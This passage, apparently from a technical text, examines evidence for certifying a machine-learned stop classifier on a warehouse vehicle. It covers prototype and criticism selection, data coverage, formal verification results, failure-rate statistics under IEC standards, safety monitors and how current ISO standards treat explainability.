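Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, approach the selection differently, and their method needs labels. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype. The balls for a class should cover as many examples of that class as possible and as few examples of other classes as possible, with few prototypes. Their method minimises

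uncovered examples + wrong coverings + λ × number of prototypes

where a wrong covering means that an example lies in the ball of a prototype from another class. They usually set λ to 1/n, so that the number of prototypes only breaks ties.

Suppose that, of the ten images, the one of the crouching worker is labelled "stop" and the other nine are labelled "go". A daylight prototype covers six images, a night prototype covers three, and the crouching worker's image covers only itself. Adding that image still improves the objective by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it becomes a prototype. Forty crouching workers among 10,000 situations would also get a prototype, because the benefit here depends on how many examples a prototype covers, not on their share of the data.

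The method can leave a group of examples without a prototype if other classes are too close. Suppose 300 cardboard boxes labelled "go" lie within the radius of every crouching worker. A "stop" prototype there would cover 40 workers correctly and 300 boxes wrongly, so the method leaves the workers uncovered. In Bien and Tibshirani's protein data, some clusters likewise got no prototype because they had too many neighbours from the other class. An engineer should therefore print the uncovered examples as well as the prototypes. A smaller radius may separate the workers from the boxes.

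The number of prototypes also shows how much a class varies. Bien and Tibshirani selected prototypes from 7,291 images of handwritten digits from American postcodes, then classified 2,007 test images by the nearest prototype. The lowest error was 2.49 percent, with 3,372 prototypes, compared with 3.09 percent with every training image. They note that the lower figure is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best result on the test images.

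That selection kept 7 of the 1,005 handwritten ones but 661 of the 731 twos, because people write ones in much the same way. The first prototype, a one, covered 986 ones, including itself, and four images of other digits. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only itself. In warehouse data, an engineer could treat the last prototypes on such a list as isolated situations, similar to criticisms.

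### The experiments of 2016

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic's prototypes on the same kind of postal digits, also classifying each image by its nearest prototype. MMD-critic's error was comparable to or lower than that of Bien and Tibshirani's method and of k-medoids, a standard clustering method. The advantage was clearest with few prototypes. A version that used the labels, by setting the similarity between images of different digits to 0, did slightly worse than the version without labels. The experiment did not test the criticisms, because this kind of classification does not use them.

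The researchers also applied MMD-critic to photographs of dogs. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Only some of these would matter to a safety engineer. A dog in a costume is an unusual dog, while the black-and-white picture is unusual only because of how it was taken or processed.

In a pilot study, four people assigned each animal photograph to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They saw examples of each group chosen in one of four ways. Each person answered 21 questions, including three for practice.

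| Examples shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants saw the same number of images in every condition except the one with all images, so the higher accuracy does not come from seeing more examples. But four people are too few to establish the benefit of criticisms. The standard deviations were 20 percentage points with criticisms and 41 with prototypes only, while the two averages differed by only 12.5 points. Kim and colleagues' slides list three participants rather than four.

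NIPS reviewers raised further objections to *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) in their published reviews. One criticised the lack of any comparison with outlier-detection methods. Another pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The task also differs from safety work, because participants learned to recognise known groups and did not have to notice that a group was missing.

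MMD-critic and outlier detectors can give opposite results. An image that resembles no other and is not a prototype has a witness score of only 1/n, or 0.0001 for 10,000 images. An outlier detector that ranks images by their distance from all others would put it first. An engineer looking for one-off hazards should therefore run such a detector as well.

### Finding gaps in the data

To validate a data set, engineers compare it with the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is supposed to work safely. For the warehouse, these would include the lighting, the speeds, the kinds of load and the postures in which people work. MMD-critic compares the prototypes only with the recorded data, not with these conditions, so it cannot return an example of a worker lying on the floor if nobody has recorded one. The engineers therefore list the conditions and count the recordings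 for each, then use the criticisms to look for conditions missing from the list.

Counting can still give a false impression, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. The European aviation authority EASA expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative. The researchers examined 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft. The altitude differences spanned 92.96 percent of the intended range, and when they divided this range into 100 bins, 89.65 percent contained data.

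Most of the differences were below 500 feet, although the intended range extended to 2,800 feet in both directions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution differs from another, was 1.04, and Stefani and colleagues treat a value of 0.5 or more as a failure. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. EASA sets no limits for either measure, so the researchers adapted theirs from common statistical conventions.

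They also had to assume a target distribution for the altitude differences, and chose a normal one. Simulated near-collisions will often have small altitude differences, so the mismatch may come as much from the assumption as from the data. An engineer who uses such measures should record where each target distribution comes from, as Stefani and colleagues do.

She can sometimes replace the assumption with recordings from the actual warehouse. The witness function can compare any two data sets, so she can subtract a situation's average similarity to the training data from its average similarity to the new recordings. If crouching workers make up 3 percent of the new recordings and 0.4 percent of the training data, they score 0.026. A group that makes up the same share of both sets scores 0. This comparison needs no labels. ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent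 another. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues gave it a target set containing only one digit, it picked almost only that digit from a mixed collection.

The new recordings are also a sample, so if 15 of 500 show a crouching worker, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for self-driving cars. It compares features such as weather and road type in a set of test scenarios with those in the cars' intended surroundings, and includes the uncertainty from limited data in the result.

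Representative data may still contain too few hazards. If workers crouch in only 0.4 percent of real situations, 40 in 10,000 is representative but may be too few for the network to learn from or for the engineer to test with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that a model fails to learn because few training images show it. The engineer should therefore set a minimum number of recordings for each hazard, in addition to any target for the overall distribution. *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a tool for assessing driving data, also treats rare and hazardous events as part of coverage.

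### Reviewing the classifier's errors

MMD-critic does not run the classifier. To study the classifier's outputs, the engineer therefore first runs it on every labelled situation and collects the errors.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 images, and 12 of those errors involve crouching workers. Crouching workers appear in 0.4 percent of all the images but 12 percent of the errors, so MMD-critic is far more likely to select them as prototypes or criticisms if it is run on the errors alone. A verifier can also compare the errors with the 9,900 correct outputs. Crouching workers appear in 12 percent of the errors and about 0.3 percent of the correct outputs, which gives a witness score of about 0.117. Night images score 0 if they make up the same share of both sets, however many errors they account for.

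Missed stops need a separate review, because needless stops may greatly outnumber them. If there are only 15, she should look at all of them, so she doesn't need an algorithm to select examples. As with the rule lists, an error won't show up if the label is wrong and matches the network's output.

The next step after finding a group of errors is to identify their cause. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) investigated how people can review clusters of data one at a time to find weaknesses in the input features, the data or the model. They connected the results with equivalence classes and with the unknown hazards that developers look for under ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles.

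If the camera could not distinguish the crouching workers from boxes, the input features would be the cause, and a different sensor might help. If the developers had recorded too few crouching workers, the cause would be the data. If the recordings are plentiful, clear and correctly labelled but the network still fails, the developers have to change the model or its training.

### Looking at the data through the network's features

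The results depend heavily on which features the engineer gives the kernel. Kim and colleagues used raw pixels for the digits, but for the dogs they used 2,048 numbers that an image network had calculated from each photograph. With raw pixels, an image of a crouching worker in a dark aisle may be more similar to an image of an empty dark aisle than to one of a crouching worker in daylight.

The choice of γ also matters, and the slides list the effect of the kernel as a question for future work. *EndoCIL* (2025), which uses MMD to choose medical endoscopy images, sums several Gaussian kernels of different widths, so the selection depends less on any single width. The engineer can also repeat the selection with different values of γ and different numbers of prototypes. The experts' time is better spent on criticisms that recur across these runs than on those that appear once.

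The engineer can take the features from the stop classifier itself, so that the selection depends on the network. *MMDCritic*, in the open-source toolkit Xplique, lets users choose a layer of their model and compares examples using the values computed at that layer. It can also return the prototypes closest to a particular input. If the network says "go" for a crouching worker and the closest prototypes are all boxes, the engineer can test whether the network confuses crouching workers with boxes.

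The tool's manual recommends the Gaussian kernel because it meets the condition for submodularity, but Szabó's calculation shows that it does so only when γ is large enough. The manual also documents functions for retrieving prototypes but none for criticisms, so the engineer may have to calculate the witness function herself.

Internal features can also hide the fault she is looking for. Suppose the network has not learned to recognise crouching people, and its features for the crouching worker are the same as for the three night images. The images then form two groups in feature space, one of six and one of four. With two daylight prototypes and one night prototype, the worker's image scores 0.07, the same as every night image, so the score does not single it out.

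The engineer should run MMD-critic on the network's features and again on features from an independent source, such as another image network. Situations that stand out only in the independent features are worth testing, because the network's own features may not capture what makes them unusual.

Other researchers use the model to select examples in different ways. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to find training images that illustrate concepts in a network's internal features, such as an eye or an ear. *Alike Parts* (2026) adds each feature's importance to the distance between examples, so two examples count as similar only if the model also relies on similar features for both. An engineer who uses importance scores this way has to check them first, as she would a LIME explanation.

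### Turning criticisms into requirements and data

Morikawa and Matsubara graded MMD-critic "partial" for specifying requirements, but a criticism becomes a requirement only if somebody who knows the warehouse interprets it. Experts should see each criticism together with its label, the network's output, the sign of its witness score and the most similar recorded situations. They then decide whether the vehicle could meet this situation in use and what it should do. Their decisions might look like this:

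| Criticism | What the experts conclude | What the engineer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worker crouching beside a pallet | Normal when people pick goods from low shelves | Adds a requirement to stop for people in any posture, and records 300 more examples |
| Image blurred by dust on the lens | Will happen again | Adds a requirement to detect a dirty lens and stop |
| Empty aisle labelled "stop" | Labelling mistake | Corrects the label and checks similar ones |
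| Forklift in an outdoor yard | The vehicle never leaves the building | Removes the image and states the limit in the operating conditions |

The experts should not delete a situation merely because it is unusual. Deleting the case of the worker beside the pallet, for example, would make the vehicle more dangerous. They also return each new requirement to the hazard analysis, which may reveal related cases that nobody has recorded, such as a worker lying on the floor.

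Criticisms may also help the people who label the data. *SAMOSA* (2025) presents a method for choosing images to label. It compares criticisms with atypical samples and suggests that atypical samples could help people label more accurately, but leaves testing this to future work. In the warehouse, the labelling instructions could include the crouching worker as an example of "stop".

After adding the 300 recordings, the engineer runs MMD-critic again, because crouching workers now make up 3.3 percent of the data and other situations may have become the worst represented. If the developers later retrain the network on the same data, the selection based on independent features remains valid, but she has to repeat the reviews of the network's errors and internal features, since both may have changed.

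## What the methods leave uncovered, and what can fill the gap

An engineer who has used all three methods on the stop classifier still cannot claim to have tested the network exhaustively, put an upper limit on how often it fails dangerously, or show that its developers controlled the learning process. Morikawa and Matsubara described five safety concepts for learned components, and the explanation methods belong to only one of them.

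### Exhaustive testing

If each of a picture's 50 segments can be visible or hidden, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. At 1,000 runs of the network per second, testing them all would take about 36,000 years. The result would cover only that picture with segments painted grey, and not a picture in which the same worker stands one step further to the left.

Testing a sample instead would require valid equivalence classes, and the classes from a CORELS rule list may not be valid for the network. Choosing the sample with MMD-critic or explaining the outputs with LIME would not make the classes valid.

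### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can justify an equivalence class for a learned model, because it proves a property for every input in a defined set. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a property as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. For the stop classifier, the input condition might be that every pixel differs by at most 1/255 of the brightness range from its value in a particular picture of a crouching worker, and the output condition might be that the network returns "stop". If a tool proves that the network returns "stop" for all such pictures, they form a valid equivalence class, and one test stands for all of them.

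Complete methods translate the network and the negation of the property into constraints. Any solution to these constraints is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. Incomplete methods calculate bounds on the network's output. They handle larger networks and never confirm a false property, but they can raise false alarms.

Suppose two neurons both pass on an input x between 0 and 1, and the network returns 0.5 plus the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is always 0.5. A tool that calculates a separate range for each neuron gets 0 to 1 for both, so it calculates an output range of −0.5 to 1.5 and cannot prove that the output stays above 0.1. If the tool divides the range of x into quarters, its ranges allow the two values to differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter. The output is then at least 0.25, which completes the proof. The best tools combine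 such ranges with branch and bound, the technique CORELS uses, but the number of cases can grow very quickly as they divide the problem.

The tools compete every year on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Weights | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
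|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not determine whether engineers can verify a network. The tool proved every property of the largest network, although some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the properties unresolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. It also failed to prove properties of the traffic-sign networks, mostly because it found slightly altered pictures that these networks misclassified.

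The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the designers of that benchmark had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample. A safety team should therefore confirm important proofs with a second tool. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no incorrect results. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

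A more serious limitation is that a typical proof covers little. One set of problems in the competition concerns indoor scenes and camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the set's 100 properties. If each proof covers a hundredth of a millimetre in both directions, an engineer would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of travel towards a single scene.

When engineers cannot state a property in terms of pixels, they can put an image generator in front of the network and state the property in terms of the generator's inputs. In another set of problems, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network must estimate that distance within a tolerance. The winner proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. Such a proof covers many realistic changes at once, but only for images the generator can produce.

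Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list two networks of the same design that classify small photographs. The one trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with only 57.2 percent for the one trained to withstand changes of 8/255.

### Whether neural coverage predicts faults

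Engineers who cannot test or prove everything could at least try to measure how much of the network their tests have exercised, but recent results give little support for relying on the reasoning behind many of these coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes that reasoning as the idea that errors are more likely when neurons are in states that ordinary inputs rarely produce.

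*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023. Neural Coverage adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary, individually and together. If two tests produce values of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Two more tests with values of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so the measure falls even though more tests have been run. Neural Coverage therefore excludes any test that lowers the total, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 percent in the experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

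*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32 percent more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures were better at recognising a varied set of tests, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations. Image classifiers may behave differently, but *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) also describes structural measures as less useful for judging test data. Surprise coverage compares a test's neuron values with those of the training data, and the paper adds that researchers have studied it only on deliberately manipulated inputs.

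Kim and colleagues mention one measure, Input Domain Coverage, that correlates strongly with fault detection. It reduces each input to a few learned features and counts the combinations of those features that appear in the tests. An engineer could use it to find gaps in her tests, but it can't replace structural coverage because it doesn't examine the inside of the network.

### The rate of dangerous failures

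Morikawa and Matsubara take a formula for acceptable performance from IEC TS 62998-1, which IEC (2019) published for sensors that protect people:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability of a safe output, L is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. The minimum P given for SIL 3 is 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁸, which allows one dangerous output in 40 million. IEC 61508 sets L at 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3, so this minimum corresponds to four demands per hour. If the warehouse vehicle met people 40 times an hour, the permitted probability of a dangerous output would be ten times lower.

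They illustrate the formula with a model that measures distance with normally distributed errors. P is the share of measurements that fall within an acceptable range. For SIL 3, this range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations in each direction. With a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the vehicle would have to tolerate errors of up to 28 centimetres. An engineer can estimate the standard deviation from a few hundred measurements, but the estimated frequency of rare large errors then comes from the assumed distribution, not from observation. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also assumes a normal distribution in an example and warns that nobody can take this for granted.

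The stop classifier returns labels, so the engineer has to count wrong ones. If it fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95 percent confidence, she needs enough trials to make this at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials without a single failure. The specification has six performance classes:

| Performance class | Permitted probability of a dangerous output | Trials needed without failure |
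|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4×10⁻³ | 1,250 |
| B | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| C | 3.0×10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| D | 2.5×10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| E (SIL 3) | 2.5×10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| F | 2.5×10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |

Running 120 million trials at one every ten seconds, day and night, would take 38 years. If one trial fails, about 190 million are needed. Testing 10,000 new situations without an error would support an error-rate limit no lower than 3 in 10,000. With 40 new crouching workers and no errors, the limit would be about 7 percent.

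The trials must also be independent. A thousand frames from one drive down an aisle may amount to little more than one trial. The inputs must also occur in the proportions that the vehicle will meet. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) shows that the error rate equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508 if each input is weighted by how often it occurs in use.

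Explanations don't reduce the number of trials needed. When LIME explains a correct output, the engineer has already counted that trial, and the thousand variants LIME uses are altered copies of one picture. The CORELS certificate sets no limit on the network's errors in use. MMD-critic selects its prototypes and criticisms deliberately, so the error rate on them doesn't estimate the rate in the warehouse. All three methods may help her find a fault sooner, but once the developers retrain to correct it, they have a new network and must start counting again.

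### Asking less of the network

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a classifier's performance means little until engineers compare it with a safety target. They can often make that target easier to reach by designing the rest of the system to tolerate some of the classifier's errors.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works through an example in which an aircraft has to recognise a particular sign while taxiing. The engineers use a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, to derive a limit of 2×10⁻⁴ on the probability of missing the sign during one taxi operation. About 15,000 independent taxi operations without a miss would support this limit, a far more practical number than 120 million.

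The system also examines several images before it confirms a sign. Suppose it must detect the sign in at least three of five images, and the model misses the sign in 2 percent of single images. If the misses are independent, the probability of three or more misses is about 0.00008, well within the limit. But a model that misses a sign in one image will often miss it in the next, because the light and the angle have hardly changed. If the model always missed the sign in either all five images or none, the probability of three or more misses would be 2 percent, 100 times the limit. The same problem would arise if the stop classifier had to confirm a crouching worker over several frames.

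### Control of the learning process

Morikawa and Matsubara rely on the practices they adapted from Automotive SPICE to control the learning process. The published part of their proposal concerns software architecture. The right-hand column below applies that part to the stop classifier.

| Automotive SPICE practice | Version for a learned component | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the architecture | Document the number of layers, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the type of training data | Why the team chose this network and these camera images |
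| Allocate the requirements | Assign requirements to each element if there are several | The person detector has to find people in any posture |
| Evaluate alternative architectures | Evaluate the design policy | A comparison with a rule list |
| Communicate the agreed architecture | Have developers and engineers agree on every change | Minutes of the meeting that approved an extra sensor |

This is documentation and doesn't explain any output, but it can reveal faults that aren't visible in the finished network, such as a training objective that leaves out safety.

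Complete records would cover every stage that Ashmore and colleagues distinguish, from managing the data to deployment. They would include how the team labelled the data, which settings it tried during training, and how it kept the verification data separate from the training data. The network might miss all 40 crouching workers even if the records were perfect.

### The five safety concepts and their costs

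Morikawa and Matsubara compared their five concepts by scoring each from 0 (none) to 3 (significant or difficult) on four criteria. Lower totals are better.

| Concept | Development work | Extra hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Redundant models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessment of the development process, including explainable AI | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
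| Evaluation of the failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

These scores from 2020 are the authors' rough judgement, and the totals can mislead. Proven in use ties for the best total, but its 3 for retraining means developers may not retrain at all. Failure-rate evaluation gets only 1 for development work, which is hard to reconcile with 120 million trials at SIL 3. Morikawa and Matsubara consider process assessment and failure-rate evaluation attractive for reducing costs, but they call the monitor the most applicable in practice.

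A **safety monitor** is a separate, conventionally programmed system that checks the learned component and brings the vehicle to a safe state when it detects danger. The monitor then has to meet the original SIL, and engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related. This requires the monitor and the learned component to be sufficiently independent. For example, a dirty window in front of both their sensors could disable both at once.

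For the warehouse vehicle, a laser scanner could limit the speed to a crawl whenever any object is within 3 metres, regardless of the network's output. The vehicle could still collect pallets, and if the network missed a worker, the vehicle would be moving slowly enough to stop on contact. However, it would be slower overall because it would also crawl past shelves. Such a monitor works only if a simple measurement is enough to recognise danger. A monitor that had to distinguish people from pallets at full speed would need its own trained classifier.

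Morikawa and Matsubara propose three or more redundant models that use different inputs, or that different teams have designed and trained on different data. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use two channels for driverless freight trains because they conclude that a single channel based on machine learning cannot meet the hazard rates for SIL 3. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one.

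If two channels in the warehouse vehicle fail independently, each with probability 1.6×10⁻⁴, both fail together with probability of about 2.5×10⁻⁸, and 19,000 failure-free trials of each channel would be more than enough evidence. But if both channels overlook the same person in one of 100,000 encounters, the vehicle fails 400 times as often as SIL 3 permits. Two networks trained on the same 40 crouching workers may well have the same weakness, while a camera and a laser scanner are less likely to share one. A second channel also makes needless stops more frequent, since either channel can stop the vehicle.

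**Proven in use.** Engineers can sometimes rely on a component's record in operation instead of new tests. The software and the processor must be exactly the same as in the recorded use, and IEC 61508 requires a long history, for example a year or more. But demonstrating the failure rate for SIL 3 by counting alone, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than three years of continuous operation for 1,000 vehicles. During that time, people in the warehouse need some other protection, such as the monitor. If the developers retrain the network in the third year to recognise people lying on the floor, the hours already recorded no longer count.

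## What an assessor can accept as evidence

Before the warehouse vehicle goes into service, an independent assessor reviews its safety case. Suppose the developers have included a CORELS rule list, LIME explanations of several dozen decisions and a set of criticisms from MMD-critic. The assessor has to decide what each of these supports, and will first look for guidance in a standard.

### What current documents say about explainability

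ISO 21448 covers road vehicles whose functions work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), applies to all industries, so it also covers warehouse vehicles. ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), is about explanations in general, not specifically about safety.

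Other documents are still in preparation. Experts on AI and on functional safety are jointly writing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, on the same subject as TR 5469. EUROCAE and SAE, which develop aviation standards, are jointly writing a document called ED-324 or ARP6983. EASA has issued guidance on machine learning as a concept paper.

| Document | Latest known status | What it does about explainability |
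|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Recommends analysing it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Describes it and suggests how to evaluate it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Describes it as a safety-related property |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in September 2025 | Describes methods and gives guidance on their use |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | In development | Part 1 is to contain requirements, but the wording is not final |
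| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Wording not final |
| EASA concept paper | Published in 2024, not binding | Sets objectives for developers who apply for approval |

According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that it bases its decisions on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in validation or testing. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, but a recommendation on machine learning in general would include them.

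Priyadershi and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 "codifies AI explainability as a safety-related property" in Annex D, but ISO labels this annex "informative", which means it contains no requirements. The main text does require a safety analysis, which Priyadershi and colleagues connect with the document's model of causes and effects. An assessor could therefore ask why the stop classifier made a dangerous error, but could not insist on LIME or any other particular method.

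ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that it cannot give detailed requirements because AI has so many applications and is changing so quickly. The document instead sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies these principles to an object detector.

The most specific advice for an assessor is in TR 5469. It considers it impractical to demand a sufficient explanation from every system in its Class II, which covers AI that engineers cannot assure with the existing safety standards alone. It still advises a documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is, in proportion to the risk. The evaluation should consider:

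- whether enough information about the system is available
- whether the intended reader can understand it
- whether the results are correct, complete and reproducible
- whether they are adequate for the confidence required.

A LIME explanation easily meets the second condition but often fails the third. TR 5469 warns that information about a decision can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. It adds that an explanation from the middle layers of a deep network cannot justify safe behaviour by itself, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate the explanation. LIME avoids this problem because it uses only the network's final output, but its explanations apply only near one input.

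TR 5469 and TS 6254 define explainability differently. TR 5469 uses an older definition, under which an explainable system expresses the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. In TS 6254, explainability means that a given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. LIME gave a worker's outline and his reflective vest a weight of 0.35 each, whether the network needed both features or only one, so an engineer who reads these weights learns which factors were important but not the reason for the decision.

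The TS 22440 series may eventually give the assessor firmer rules. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 under the title *Artificial intelligence* and describes it as requirements to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, the assessor of the warehouse vehicle has to judge the developers' argument on its merits.

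### What certification experts expect of explanations

Assessors may judge such arguments differently, since the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether explanations belong in certification. The researchers approached people from their own networks who knew about both AI certification and explainable AI, and whose current projects or publications covered at least one of the two. They conducted 17 interviews and excluded two because the interviewees lacked the necessary expertise.

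The sceptics among the remaining 15 thought limits on measured performance would be more important, or that explanations of complex systems could never be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and should include anything that helps find them. They also wanted human inspectors to remain part of the process.

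The summaries of the individual interviews show how far apart the experts were:

| Expected impact | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

The most optimistic expert was an active explainable AI researcher with comparatively little certification experience. Of the six with the most certification expertise, three expected a medium impact and three expected less. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern. People who already work with explanation methods may also think more highly of them than the average assessor does.

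There was more agreement that explanations can reveal faults but cannot assure safety. Interviewees described projects in which explanations revealed errors in an image application, bias in a text application, and new groups in a dataset that specialists found sensible. Almost all the experts also thought that explainability cannot really be measured, or can be measured only through user studies. If they are right, developers will find it hard to set the pass/fail criterion that ISO 21448 allows.

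Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of the standard, but usually presume that the evidence itself is correct. This is reasonable for a braking test, which records a measurement. But with LIME, an honest engineer can submit a correctly calculated explanation that gives a false impression of the network. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

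Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods. Or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced each explanation, but they would need detailed knowledge of AI and explanation methods. The developers of the stop classifier can largely avoid the problem by submitting the network's test results and using the explanations only to show why they chose those tests.

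### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues argue, by contrast, that explanations belong in a safety argument. Their example is a neural network for intensive care that predicts whether a patient on a mechanical ventilator will be ready to breathe unaided in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

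Jia and colleagues first cite better performance to justify choosing a neural network over a model that people can read, then rely on explanations to compensate for the lost readability. The network ranked a random patient from one class above a random patient from the other about 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for logistic regression and 81 percent for a decision tree.

The first explanation helped Jia and colleagues decide which patients to train on. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without them, and picked a test case that only the network trained without them got right. They then calculated how much each training case had helped or harmed the other network's prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed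 the tube again, so the researchers excluded this group from training.

This is weak evidence for the decision. It concerns a single patient, chosen because the networks disagreed, and an assessor can conclude little from three out of 15 without knowing how common such patients were in the training data. The assessor would also want to know how the final network performs on the kinds of patients it never saw in training.

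The second explanation ranked the network's inputs by their average importance. The top five included the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air and the ventilator's mode, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to rules here because clinicians can agree on the important factors more easily than on a set of rules. The warehouse is different because its engineers have to write down rules anyway.

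For the third explanation, a program searched for changes to one patient's data that would reverse the prediction. It found three examples, each changing at least five of the 25 inputs. Jia and colleagues interpret this as robustness for that patient and acknowledge that they would have to examine many more. The program may also have missed a reversal that needs fewer changes.

The structure of the argument is more useful to the assessor than these results. Jia and colleagues divide the claims about clinical validity and robustness into two parts each. The first is that the explanation method was a reasonable choice, and the second is what the explanation showed. The assessor can then reject the choice of method without disputing the calculation. But there is no agreed standard for judging that choice, and Jia and colleagues cite two evaluations that reached different conclusions about the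 same explanation methods.

The researchers don't claim that the explanations make the network safe. Their published argument is incomplete, nobody had used the network on patients when it was published, and they expect clinical trials will often be needed before approval. Their position is therefore close to that of the experts who would accept explanations as one small piece of evidence.

The ranking of inputs matches what clinicians expected, but the reflective vest also looked like a sensible feature. Jia and colleagues could have strengthened the claim by testing the network on pairs of patients who differ in one of the important inputs.

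### Claims that the evidence can support

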